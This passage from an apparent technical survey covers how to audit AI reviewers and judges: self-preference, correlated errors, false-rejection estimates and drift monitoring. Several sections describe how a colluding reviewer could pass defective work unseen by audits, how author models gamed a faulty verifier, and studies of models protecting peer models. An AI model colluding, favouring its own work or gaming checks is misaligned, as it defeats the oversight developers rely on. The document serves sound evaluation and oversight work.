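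Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect on the bias. It was strongest when the model had just produced the work itself, and much weaker or absent when the researchers substituted someone else's work. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss most of the problem. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, but moving the review to a new conversation is easy.

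A model can favour its own work without a plan, a message or a second model. Khullar and colleagues note that the result can look like collusion, since the model approves its own bad work.

### Tests that found no favouritism

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's choices. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 out of 7 and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, self-preference was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06).

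This test contained no prose for judges to find familiar, so the result fits Awuni and colleagues' explanation. Labels still affected scores. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Khullar and colleagues found that similar labels had little effect, perhaps because code leaves less room for taste than story ideas do.

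The other null result comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers. The researchers planted errors in research papers, and three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether each AI-written review had caught them. Judges credited reviewers from their own family with fewer catches than the other two judges did. The difference was −1.37 percentage points on astrophysics papers (95% interval −2.41 to −0.39) and −0.17 points on machine-learning papers (−0.97 to 0.66).

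The judges had a description of each planted error, so this was close to marking with an answer key, and the result may not extend to open-ended judgements of quality. As Zubeldia and colleagues point out, the test also can't detect a preference that all three judges share. One of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's decisions without seeing its verdicts and disagreed with the panel on five. In all five, the panel had credited a review with catching an error and the researcher had not. This pattern is consistent with shared leniency, but five cases from one paper are weak evidence for it.

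### Two reviewers that reject the same sound work

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of sound work. If their mistakes are independent, both will reject 0.25% of it (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 of every 10,000 sound submissions. An audit of 10,000 finds that both rejected the same 200. That is eight times the expected number and far too many to be a coincidence, so the reviewers' mistakes are related.

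The audit doesn't show why the reviewers' wrongful rejections overlap. Perhaps one submission in eight is hard to follow, and each reviewer rejects 40% of those at random and none of the rest. Each reviewer would then wrongly reject 12.5% × 40% = 5% of the work, and both would reject 12.5% × 40% × 40% = 2%. These rates would match the audit exactly, even though the reviewers share no misconception and never communicate.

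Two reviewers that reject the same submissions might also have learned the same false rule about a programming language, or be biased against the same author model's style. One might have seen the other's verdict, or they might be colluding against a competitor. Some of the 200 submissions may also be defective after all, as in Farrag's study, and two good reviewers would both reject those.

Whatever the cause, the second reviewer is less useful than it seems. A developer who rejects work only when both reviewers reject it would expect to lose 0.25% of sound work but would actually lose 2%.

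### Testing for dependence

Kuai and colleagues designed a test that accounts for question difficulty. They gave 18 models exam questions and measured each question's difficulty by how many of the other models got it wrong. For each pair of models, they estimated how often each would fail at a given level of difficulty, multiplied the two probabilities, and compared the result with how often both actually failed. Failures on easy questions count for more, because two capable models are unlikely to miss the same easy question by chance. In the example above, the test would find no shared failures beyond those explained by difficulty, since 40% × 40% accounts for all the joint rejections of hard work.

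A second test asks whether the models gave the same wrong answer. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the researchers estimated the appeal of each from the other models' mistakes. If the three wrong options attract 60%, 30% and 10% of mistaken models, two models that err independently will choose the same one 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Only a higher rate of matching suggests a connection between the models.

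The tests found connections within families and between models from different developers, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. Judges' approvals also tended to be less reliable for models whose errors resembled the judge's own, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. However, approvals also become less reliable when a model gives more wrong answers, so shared errors may not explain the whole correlation.

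The method also misses misconceptions that nearly every model shares, because the affected questions look difficult and the test attributes the shared errors to that difficulty. Kuai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't identify what causes the connections it finds.

### How much agreement is worth

A common way to express dependence is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this is

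n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The two reviewers in the example have an error correlation of about 0.37, so together they are worth about 1.5 independent reviewers. Three papers from 2026 make the same calculation for panels of judges: *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim), *SynthAVE*, which describes a system for labelling products, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent judges |
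|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

In the last panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one.

The three strongest models in the table were right 91–93% of the time, but made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A faulty answer key could account for some of this, because an item with the wrong label will count against every accurate judge. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation for the small open models. But those models make many more mistakes, so a few bad labels would affect their results less.

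On matters of taste, model judges can agree with each other but not with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), models and people rated answers in Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.36 both among models and among people, but only 0.21 between models and people. On a rating with checkable requirements, the correlation between models and people was 0.42, much closer to the 0.47 among people. Averaging the scores of more models brought the result closer to the models' shared opinion rather than to people's.

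Letting models discuss a case doesn't make them independent either. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases in which several AI agents discussed a medical question. Agents repeated their initial views in 98% of cases, and a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority in 5%. Sometimes agents chose the same answer for incompatible reasons, and the system reported a consensus.

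### Comparing the stated grounds

Such contradictions are visible only if reviewers give reasons. Reasons would also help identify some causes of the 200 joint rejections. If both reviewers wrongly claim in 150 cases that a particular sorting function changes the original list, they probably share a misconception. A developer can confirm this by asking each reviewer about the function directly or by submitting new programs that use it.

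As in Kuai and colleagues' second test, the developer needs to know how often the reviewers' reasons would match by chance. Two reviewers that both write "fails on edge cases" have hardly agreed on anything. If both make the same specific false claim, such as giving the same wrong output for a particular input, that is much stronger evidence that the match is not due to chance.

If the reviewers give different reasons, a shared misconception is less likely. The work may be hard to follow, so each reviewer gets lost in a different place. Or both may dislike something about the work that neither mentions and find different faults to justify rejecting it. If their reasons are correct, the answer key is wrong.

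Comparing reasons is much less useful for detecting collusion. Colluding reviewers could agree on one false reason or each invent a different one, and identical wording might only mean that one reviewer had read the other's report. Running both reviewers again without contact between them would be more informative. If they still reject the same 200 submissions, communication between them wasn't the cause.

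### Collusion to accept bad work

There is less evidence of collusion between reviewers and author models than of favouritism or shared errors. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define collusion as agents coordinating to steer a system away from its intended goal. They recommend examining both messages and actions, because models sometimes discuss colluding without doing it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes act to protect another model. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs: a replication and deep dive*, found no significant difference between how models treated another model and how they treated a human employee at risk of being fired, so the behaviour may not be loyalty to other AIs.

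A rule that requires checkable grounds would make it harder to collude against good work, because anyone could test an invented defect.

A reviewer can collude to accept bad work without giving a false reason for any rejection. Suppose an author model submits 100 defective programs. An honest reviewer would reject 90 of them, while a colluding one rejects 60 and gives a working counterexample each time. An auditor can check every rejection and find nothing wrong. Requiring reasons for rejections can't expose the 30 extra defective programs that the colluding reviewer accepted. It also can't expose favouritism or a shared blind spot that lets bad work through. A low rejection rate might raise suspicion, but it could also mean that the author model had improved.

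### Possible remedies

One remedy is to require reasons for acceptances too. These should be claims that someone can test, such as "the function returns 0 for an empty list", rather than "I found no problems". If a claim is false, the reviewer was wrong or dishonest, though the claim alone doesn't show which. A colluding reviewer could stick to easy checks, so the developer should choose the checks in advance. Reviewers would also have to write many more explanations, unless the developer asked for them only in a random sample of acceptances.

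Another method is to plant flaws and count how many the reviewer misses. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors of different kinds and severities in 30 papers, with no more than four in any copy, and used unaltered copies to measure false alarms. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. A high miss rate is not evidence of collusion, since some reviewers miss many errors without colluding.

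Planting equally difficult flaws in different models' work is more revealing. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 flaws in one model's programs and 60 of 100 in another's, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 32. With only 20 flaws per model, the same rates would be compatible with no difference.

Tests that use planted flaws can still miss favouritism. Khullar and colleagues found that models are most lenient with work they have just produced, and work containing a flaw that someone else inserted isn't quite the model's own. The reviewer might also recognise that it is being tested, or the planted flaws might not include the kind that both it and the author model overlook.

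Using reviewers from a different family than the author model should reduce favouritism, but it may not reduce shared errors much. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 within one provider and 0.42 across providers. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But small models make more mistakes, and the majority vote of a mixed panel of eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for that of the three leading models alone.

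Different checking methods may help more. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, runs a fixed set of checks on a paper's numbers, while Claude Code writes its own scripts. Skepthical caught 80% of the planted numerical errors and Claude Code caught 91%. Their misses were almost unrelated, so only about 2% of the errors would get past both. Both systems use Claude Opus 4.7, but Skepthical also uses models from OpenAI and Google, which may account for some of the difference.

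## Estimating how much rejected work was sound

Planting flaws in work shows how much bad work a reviewer accepts. Estimating how much sound work the reviewer rejects is harder, because most pipelines never use rejected work, so nobody finds out whether it was sound.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant, so the known outcomes come only from people the judge considered safe to release. D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for evaluating a decision system come from the system one hopes to improve.

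Suppose a code reviewer accepts 9,000 programs and rejects 1,000, and 90 of the accepted programs later fail. The record shows that 1% of accepted programs were defective, but it would be the same whether 10 or 900 of the rejected programs were sound.

Retraining a reviewer on such a record can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which a decision-maker accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. The rule that fits those cases best is the most extreme one available, because none of them counts against it.

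Lenders have the same problem, since they never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Estimating those missing outcomes is called *reject inference*. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tests it on unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. In that sample, 66% of borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had accepted in the usual way.

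Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how many good borrowers Monedo turned away. It usually accepted 20–40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, the accepted borrowers included about 12 (0.3 × 39) of the 66 bad risks in every 100 applicants. The other 54 must be among the 70 rejected applicants, so about 22% of the people Monedo rejected would have repaid.

Without the random loans, Monedo would have had to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The simplest guess, that they would all have defaulted, produced the worst of the ten credit-scoring models that Kozodoi and colleagues compared. It ranked a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one 67% of the time. A model that ignored rejected applicants did so 80% of the time, and one that used the best method of inferring their outcomes did so 82% of the time. A training pipeline that gives every rejected answer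 a zero makes the same assumption as the worst model, that everything rejected was bad.

Monedo had to risk money to learn whether rejected applicants would repay, but a developer can run a rejected program in isolation or reread a rejected proof, provided the pipeline has kept it. Permission classifiers are an exception, because running a blocked command on the real system could, for example, delete a database. The pipeline should also keep everything the reviewer saw. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a decision-maker relied on information missing from the record, the data may yield only a range of possible answers.

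Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial way around the problem called *contraction*, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. A simple version works for AI reviewers if the pipeline assigns work to them at random. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 900 of 1,000 programs, and 855 of these prove sound. A strict reviewer accepts 700 of another 1,000, and 686 prove sound. Both batches should contain about the same number of sound programs, so the strict reviewer probably rejected at least 855 − 686 = 169 of them, or 56% of its 300 rejections. The number is higher if the lenient reviewer also rejected sound work.

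### Rechecking a random sample

The most direct remedy is to pick rejections at random and review them again. Suppose a reviewer has rejected 10,000 pieces of work. If someone rechecks 400 of them and finds that 24 were sound, the best estimate is that 6% of all the rejections were wrong.

Another sample of 400 would give a slightly different answer. A standard formula for this uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is

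[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share found in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from 4.1% to 8.8%, so between about 410 and 880 of the 10,000 rejections were probably wrong. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as much work. If 96 of 1,600 rejections were wrong, it would run from 4.9% to 7.3%.

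The 6% is the share of rejected work that was sound. To get the false-rejection rate, which is the share of sound work that the reviewer rejects, the developer also has to sample accepted work. Suppose the reviewer accepted 30,000 pieces and about 29,000 of them were sound. Adding the 600 sound pieces it rejected gives a total of about 29,600, so the false-rejection rate is 2.0%. Both figures describe only the period that the samples came from.

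### Rare errors and unreliable second opinions

If only 0.5% of rejections are wrong, a sample of 400 will contain two mistakes on average, and about one such sample in seven will contain none. When a sample contains no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 3/400, or 0.75%, by a common rule of thumb.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, gives a formula for the smallest difference in error rates that stands out from chance:

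2√(ε(1 − ε)/n),

where ε is the error rate and n is the number of cases checked. It follows that an auditor who wants to know the error rate to within half its own value needs about 16(1 − ε)/ε cases. That is 250 cases when 6% of rejections are wrong, 3,200 when 0.5% are, and 16,000 when 0.1% are. The last figure is more than all the rejections in the example.

Wang's main result is that calibration is harder to check than accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. On a benchmark of 14,042 questions, a difference in accuracy had to exceed 0.6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, while a difference in calibration had to exceed 2.8. This matters for any pipeline that rejects work when a reviewer's confidence falls below a threshold.

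The second reviewer makes mistakes too. Let w be the true share of wrong rejections, s the chance that the second reviewer recognises sound work, and e the chance that it mistakes defective work for sound. The share of rejections it overturns is

w × s + (1 − w) × e.

Suppose it overturns 6% and s is 90%. The true share of wrong rejections then depends heavily on e:

| Defective work mistaken for sound (e) | True share of wrong rejections | Wrong rejections among 10,000 |
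|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | about 670 |
| 2% | 4.5% | about 450 |
| 5% | 1.2% | about 120 |

A second reviewer that mistakes one defective piece in twenty for sound would make the problem look five times as bad as it is. To estimate s and e, people need to check some of the rejections it overturned and some it upheld. Xu and colleagues manually checked only overturned rejections, so their figure of 38.5% could be too low. Answer keys are no more reliable, as Farrag found when correcting the code-review benchmarks.

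### Why unequal rejection rates don't show bias

An auditor may also want to know whether a reviewer treats all authors equally. Rejection rates are easy to compare because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, this requires no knowledge of outcomes. But they can differ for innocent reasons. Suppose a reviewer rejects 95% of defective programs and 4% of sound ones, whoever wrote them:

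| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defective programs | 300 | 100 |
| Correct rejections | 285 | 95 |
| False rejections | 28 | 36 |
| Rejection rate | 31.3% | 13.1% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Share of sound programs rejected | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The reviewer holds both models to the same standard, but only the last row shows this. The rejection rate makes the reviewer seem biased against A, and the share of rejections that are wrong makes it seem biased against B, because B's work has fewer real defects to reject.

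Even the last row can mislead if the two models work on different problems. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. If 40% of a model's correct answers were to such hard problems and 60% to easy ones, this verifier would reject 20% of its correct work. It would reject 5.4% for a second model with only 10% of its correct answers on hard problems. The verifier would then appear to favour the second model, even with no information about which model wrote each answer.

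A *matched comparison* avoids this by comparing sound answers from both models to the same problems, or at least to equally difficult ones. It accounts only for the differences that the auditor thought to match, and matching on the wrong thing can hide bias. If the auditor compares programs that received the same quality score from the reviewer, and that score is itself biased, the reviewer will appear to treat the two groups equally. When the suspected cause is a label such as an author's name, a cue-swap test is better because the work is identical under each label.

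Assessing an author model that submits little work takes a large random sample. A model responsible for 5% of rejections would contribute only about 20 to a sample of 400, and Wang calculates that testing a group of that size takes 20 times as much data as testing everyone together. Drawing a separate sample for each author model requires less auditing.

### Appeals and triggered checks

Many systems recheck a rejection only if someone complains or a rule flags it. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are. Suppose authors appeal 500 of 10,000 rejections and win 150 times. The 30% success rate is little evidence about the other 9,500 rejections. The overall share of wrong rejections would be 1.5% if none of those were wrong, and 30% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

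A random sample can show how well the appeals are working. If it suggests that 600 rejections were wrong, appeals identified only a quarter of them. Author models may defend their own work poorly, as in the geometry example, where the model gave up a correct answer when the reviewer objected. Appeals from a model that contested every rejection would be no more informative.

Rules for triggering a check often target only one kind of error. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) audited the scores that a judge gave to AI agents. It used rules to flag suspicious cases, such as a positive score for a run that produced nothing. A second judge from a different model family then either kept the score or set it to zero. This removed 143 unsupported positive scores from a benchmark of 9,218 runs. But the procedure can't raise a score, so an agent that completed its task and wrongly received a zero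 keeps the zero.

Developers can target the cases most likely to be wrong and still get an overall estimate, as long as they sample the rest too. Say a reviewer was unsure about 2,000 of its 10,000 rejections and confident about 8,000. Rechecking 200 from each group finds 20 mistakes among the unsure rejections and 2 among the confident ones, or 10% and 1%. The overall share is

(2,000 × 10% + 8,000 × 1%) / 10,000 = 2.8%.

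Pooling the 22 mistakes out of 400 would give 5.5%, nearly twice as high.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems with tests that accept or reject each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In more than a third of the 138, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way and rejected others that worked. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful, partly because of these faults and partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

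The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, where one would expect to find bad tests. For the whole benchmark, the audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were faulty. The audit doesn't show what share of rejected solutions were right, because a model can write a bad solution to a problem with a bad test.

The benchmark's tests also accept some bad work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, for 28.5% of the sampled problems, repeated attempts produced a known-incorrect solution that passed. Loosening a strict test may let more of these through, so an audit should count both sound work that was rejected and bad work that was accepted.

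### Mathematics verifiers that reject correct answers

According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based verifiers accept an average of 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35–58% in general science.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, started with 4,990 answers known to be correct, whereas most audits start with rejected answers and look for sound ones. Xin rewrote each answer in ways that can't change its meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer was therefore certainly wrong, and no second reviewer was needed to check it. Four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, counting only the formats each is meant to handle. Two of the four were the same software with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers.

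These percentages don't show how often the verifiers reject correct answers in practice, because real models don't produce all of Xin's variations equally often.

One verifier in the study failed to return a verdict on 12.7% of correct answers, but it never rejected one that it managed to process. If a pipeline recorded these failures as rejections, its developers would look for the fault in how the verifier compares answers, although the fault is in how it reads them.

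### What false rejections cost in training

Xu and colleagues also found that by the end of ordinary training with a rule-based verifier, the verifier had rejected at least one correct answer on about half of the problems. They then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck every answer the verifier rejected. Using TinyV during training increased the resources needed by about 6%.

| Final accuracy | Verifier alone | Verifier with TinyV |
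|---|---|---|
| General model, hard-to-verify problems | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| General model, average of three other tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics model, hard-to-verify problems | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Mathematics model, average of three other tests | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Most of the benefit was on problems the researchers picked because their answers are hard to verify. They also chose training problems known to produce false rejections, so the gain from an ordinary set of problems would probably be smaller. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Rule-based and model-based verifiers produced about equally good author models when the training answers were mostly numbers, but results varied a lot when the answers were complex mathematical expressions.

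Developers can estimate the false-rejection rate by rechecking a sample of rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that has a small model recheck about 10% of the verifier's rejections, then adjusts the training signal to compensate for the estimated rate. When the verifier's false rejections depended on the format of the answer, the method raised the author model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

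Author models sometimes learn to get around a faulty rule. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment with a verifier that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task, though later than they would have otherwise. If a verifier rejects every answer on some subject, however, the model cannot get around the rule and learns nothing from those problems.

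Researchers haven't settled whether false rejections or false acceptances do more harm in training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the author model scored 20.8 with an accurate verifier. It scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when the same overall level of error came mostly from false acceptances. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that accepting most correct answers isn't enough to make a verifier useful for training, but cautions that its results don't show which kind of error is worse.

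### What recorded grounds add to an audit

A developer can make all of these estimates from verdicts alone, as the error-rate view requires. With recorded reasons, the audit takes less work and its results are easier to act on.

Suppose a full review takes 20 minutes. Rechecking 400 rejections that give no reasons would then take 133 hours. If 340 of them instead came with a counterexample that someone could confirm in a minute, and only the other 60 needed a full review, the job would take about 26 hours. The 60 include any rejections whose stated reason fails the check. A confirmed counterexample can still rest on a misreading of the requirements. Fully reviewing a few dozen of the 340, without looking at the stated reason first, would show how often that happens.

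Grounds can also show that many mistakes have the same cause. If 18 of the 24 wrong rejections in the sample cite the same defect, the developer can search all 10,000 rejections for it. Xin's results show how useful sorting by cause can be. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one verifier's wrong rejections, which had been attributed in earlier work to the difficulty of reading mathematical notation. The software could avoid many of these errors by ignoring a full stop at the end of an answer. Sorting works less well for AI reviewers whose stated grounds had little to do with their verdicts, since it may point to the wrong cause.

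The grounds given for rejections can reveal a faulty rule before anyone runs an audit. If an update makes a verifier reject every answer that ends in a full stop, the overall rejection rate may rise too little to attract attention, but a hundred new rejections with the same ground are easy to notice. A rule-based verifier writes no rationale, but its developers can have it log the two answers it compared. An entry such as "expected 12, received 12." shows that the answers differ only by a full stop.

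## Detecting when a reviewer's standards have drifted

An estimate of a reviewer's error rate can go out of date as soon as someone changes the reviewer. The first sign might be a rise in its rejection rate, say from 8% of submissions last month to 12% this month. The author model may be submitting worse work, an update may have made the reviewer stricter, or the developers may have raised the standard on purpose. Only the second is *drift*, a change in the reviewer's standards while the intended standard stays the same.

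An AI reviewer's standards can change a lot between model versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same 183 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of them, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, favoured accepting 10%. No paper moved from reject to accept. In a smaller test, Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, and their acceptance rates still differed by 79 percentage points.

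A newer version of a model can be more lenient or stricter than the one before it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on student essays marked out of 1,000. One Claude Sonnet update raised the average mark by 45 points, and the next lowered it by 133.

### How an anchor set works

An *anchor set* is a fixed group of items with human labels that never change. If the reviewer scores the same items differently than it used to, the items can't be the reason. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this into a monitoring method:

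1. Before monitoring starts, set aside some items that people have scored. Li used 200.
2. Have the reviewer score all of them, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones. This baseline need not be zero, since a reviewer that has always been a little harsh hasn't drifted.
3. During normal operation, pick an anchor at random after every fifth piece of work and have the current reviewer score it.
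4. After each anchor, update a running test of whether the gap has moved from the baseline.
5. Run a second test on the ordinary work, which raises an alarm if scores fall.
6. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within 300 items of the other test, attribute the change to the reviewer. Otherwise, attribute it to the author model.

The running test in step 4 has to stay reliable when people check it constantly. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if it is run once. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who keeps repeating such a test will eventually get a false alarm. Li tried a common version that retests recent scores whenever a new one arrives, and it raised false alarms in 75% of runs without drift.

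Li's alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each anchor score arrives, stakes some of it on the reviewer having become harsher. With scores between 0 and 1, the result multiplies the money by

1 + λ(b − g),

where λ is the size of the stake, g is (reviewer's score − human score + 1) / 2, and b is the baseline average of g. If the reviewer hasn't changed, g averages b and the bets are fair. The chance that fair bets will ever turn one unit into 100 is at most 1%, however long the betting goes on. The test therefore stays valid no matter how often anyone looks at it.

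Suppose b is 0.5 and an update lowers every score by 0.2, so g falls to 0.4. With λ set to 1, each anchor multiplies the money by 1.1, and the total passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 pieces of ordinary work. Real scores vary, so the total grows more slowly. For each criterion, Li runs one bet on harsher scoring and another on more lenient scoring. With five criteria, there are ten bets, and the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

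### Li's results

Li tested the method on assistant answers and on summaries, with 60 runs of 1,200 items for each condition and a change after item 300. One change replaced the reviewer with a different Gemini model, which raised average scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. The method attributed this to the reviewer in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection was slow, typically taking about 500 items. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored every 20 items, the method caught the change in four of 60 runs on each dataset.

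The other change was a stricter prompt. This makes attribution harder, because a stricter reviewer also lowers the scores of ordinary work, which can make the author model look worse. The method correctly identified a reviewer change in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the author model had also got worse, but the method is designed to report only the reviewer change when both occur. The developer has to fix the reviewer before checking the author model.

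With too few anchors, the method can attribute a change to the wrong model, which can be worse than missing the change. In a simulation with a much harsher reviewer and the smaller anchor budget, the method attributed the change to the author model in 48 of 60 runs, because the test on ordinary work raised its alarm long before the anchor test did. A developer might then have rolled back an author model that was working well.

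The guarantee against false alarms also depends on an accurate baseline. Li treats the baseline as exact, which is true only if an unchanged reviewer gives an anchor the same score every time. Ayyagari's reruns showed that judges don't always repeat their verdicts, so a baseline from a single pass will be slightly off, and a test that runs long enough may report that error as drift. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the problem. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that a related kind of detector, used in forecasting, raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real data, and recommends counting the alarms on data known to be clean.

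### Two explanations for a rise from 8% to 12%

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the developer has 600 anchors, of which people have judged 500 sound and 100 defective. The anchors could give either of these results:

| | Last month | This month, anchors stable | This month, anchors shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming work rejected | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Sound anchors rejected (of 500) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
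| Defective anchors rejected (of 100) | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Estimated share of incoming work that is defective | 4.7% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| Estimated false rejections per 1,000 submissions | 38 | 36 | 76 |

The estimated share of defective work is

(r − f) / (c − f),

where r is the rejection rate for incoming work, f the share of sound anchors rejected, and c the share of defective anchors rejected. This assumes that the reviewer treats incoming work much as it treats the anchors. The estimates are rough, since a small error in f changes them considerably.

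If the anchors are stable, the author model is producing about twice as much defective work as before, and loosening the reviewer would let more of it through. If they have shifted, the work is about as good as last month's, but the reviewer is wrongly rejecting twice as much of it. In that case, the developer should restore the earlier version of the reviewer and discard any training signals based on this month's verdicts.

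Before attributing the shift to an update, the developer should check that it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged reviewer. If the reviewer now rejects 22 sound anchors it previously accepted and accepts two it previously rejected, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A deliberate change of standard would also change the reviewer's verdicts on the anchors. If the developers have told the reviewer to reject functions without documentation, the frozen labels reflect the old rule, and someone has to relabel the anchors. If the newly rejected anchors all lack documentation, the reviewer is doing what the developers asked.

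### Correcting a shift

When the developer knows the date of an update, it can have both versions score the same anchors and compare the scores. Sunkavalli calculates that 20 essays would usually be enough to detect four of the five version changes. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100 essays.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of drift that need different responses. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the developer can recalibrate them. If the reviewer now ranks the work differently, no conversion of old scores will reproduce the new ranking, so the work needs rescoring. If the reviewer gives nearly everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it. After an update, Mistral Small gave 93% of research proposals an identical score.

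Recalibration corrects averages better than individual verdicts. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each version's offset, and correcting for it removed almost all of the 133-point drop between the two Sonnet versions. But across all 12 judges, a similar correction only reduced the typical error on an essay from 191 points to 160.

Another option is to set a new threshold for each version. Guo's two Opus versions gave the same verdict on 32 of 56 papers when they used their original ratings, and on an average of 46.5 when each accepted its own top 30%. However, a reviewer that always accepts the top 30% will do so even if all the work gets worse.

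### Weekly human checks at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix that compares its AI judges' decisions with people's every week. One model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and the judges check them. A rejected explanation goes back to the model that wrote it, along with the judge's reason, for up to three retries. If it still fails, the system drops it.

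Each week, people label about 300 explanations. The sample includes some that passed first time, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people rate each one, and the majority decides the correct label. The judge's score on measures such as the share of bad explanations it catches must be at least

average human rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

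If three raters catch 92%, 95% and 98% of the bad explanations, the average is 95% and the standard deviation is 3 points, so the judge must catch at least 89%, which is two standard deviations below the average. The limit is looser when raters disagree more, so the judge isn't penalised for a difficult week. But careless raters would also loosen it, and a standard deviation from three people is a very rough estimate.

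A score below the limit triggers an automatic revision of the judge's rubric. A person must approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the old one remains available in case the new one performs badly. The judges' scores never fell below the limit during a five-week test with tens of millions of viewers, so this procedure has not yet been used in production.

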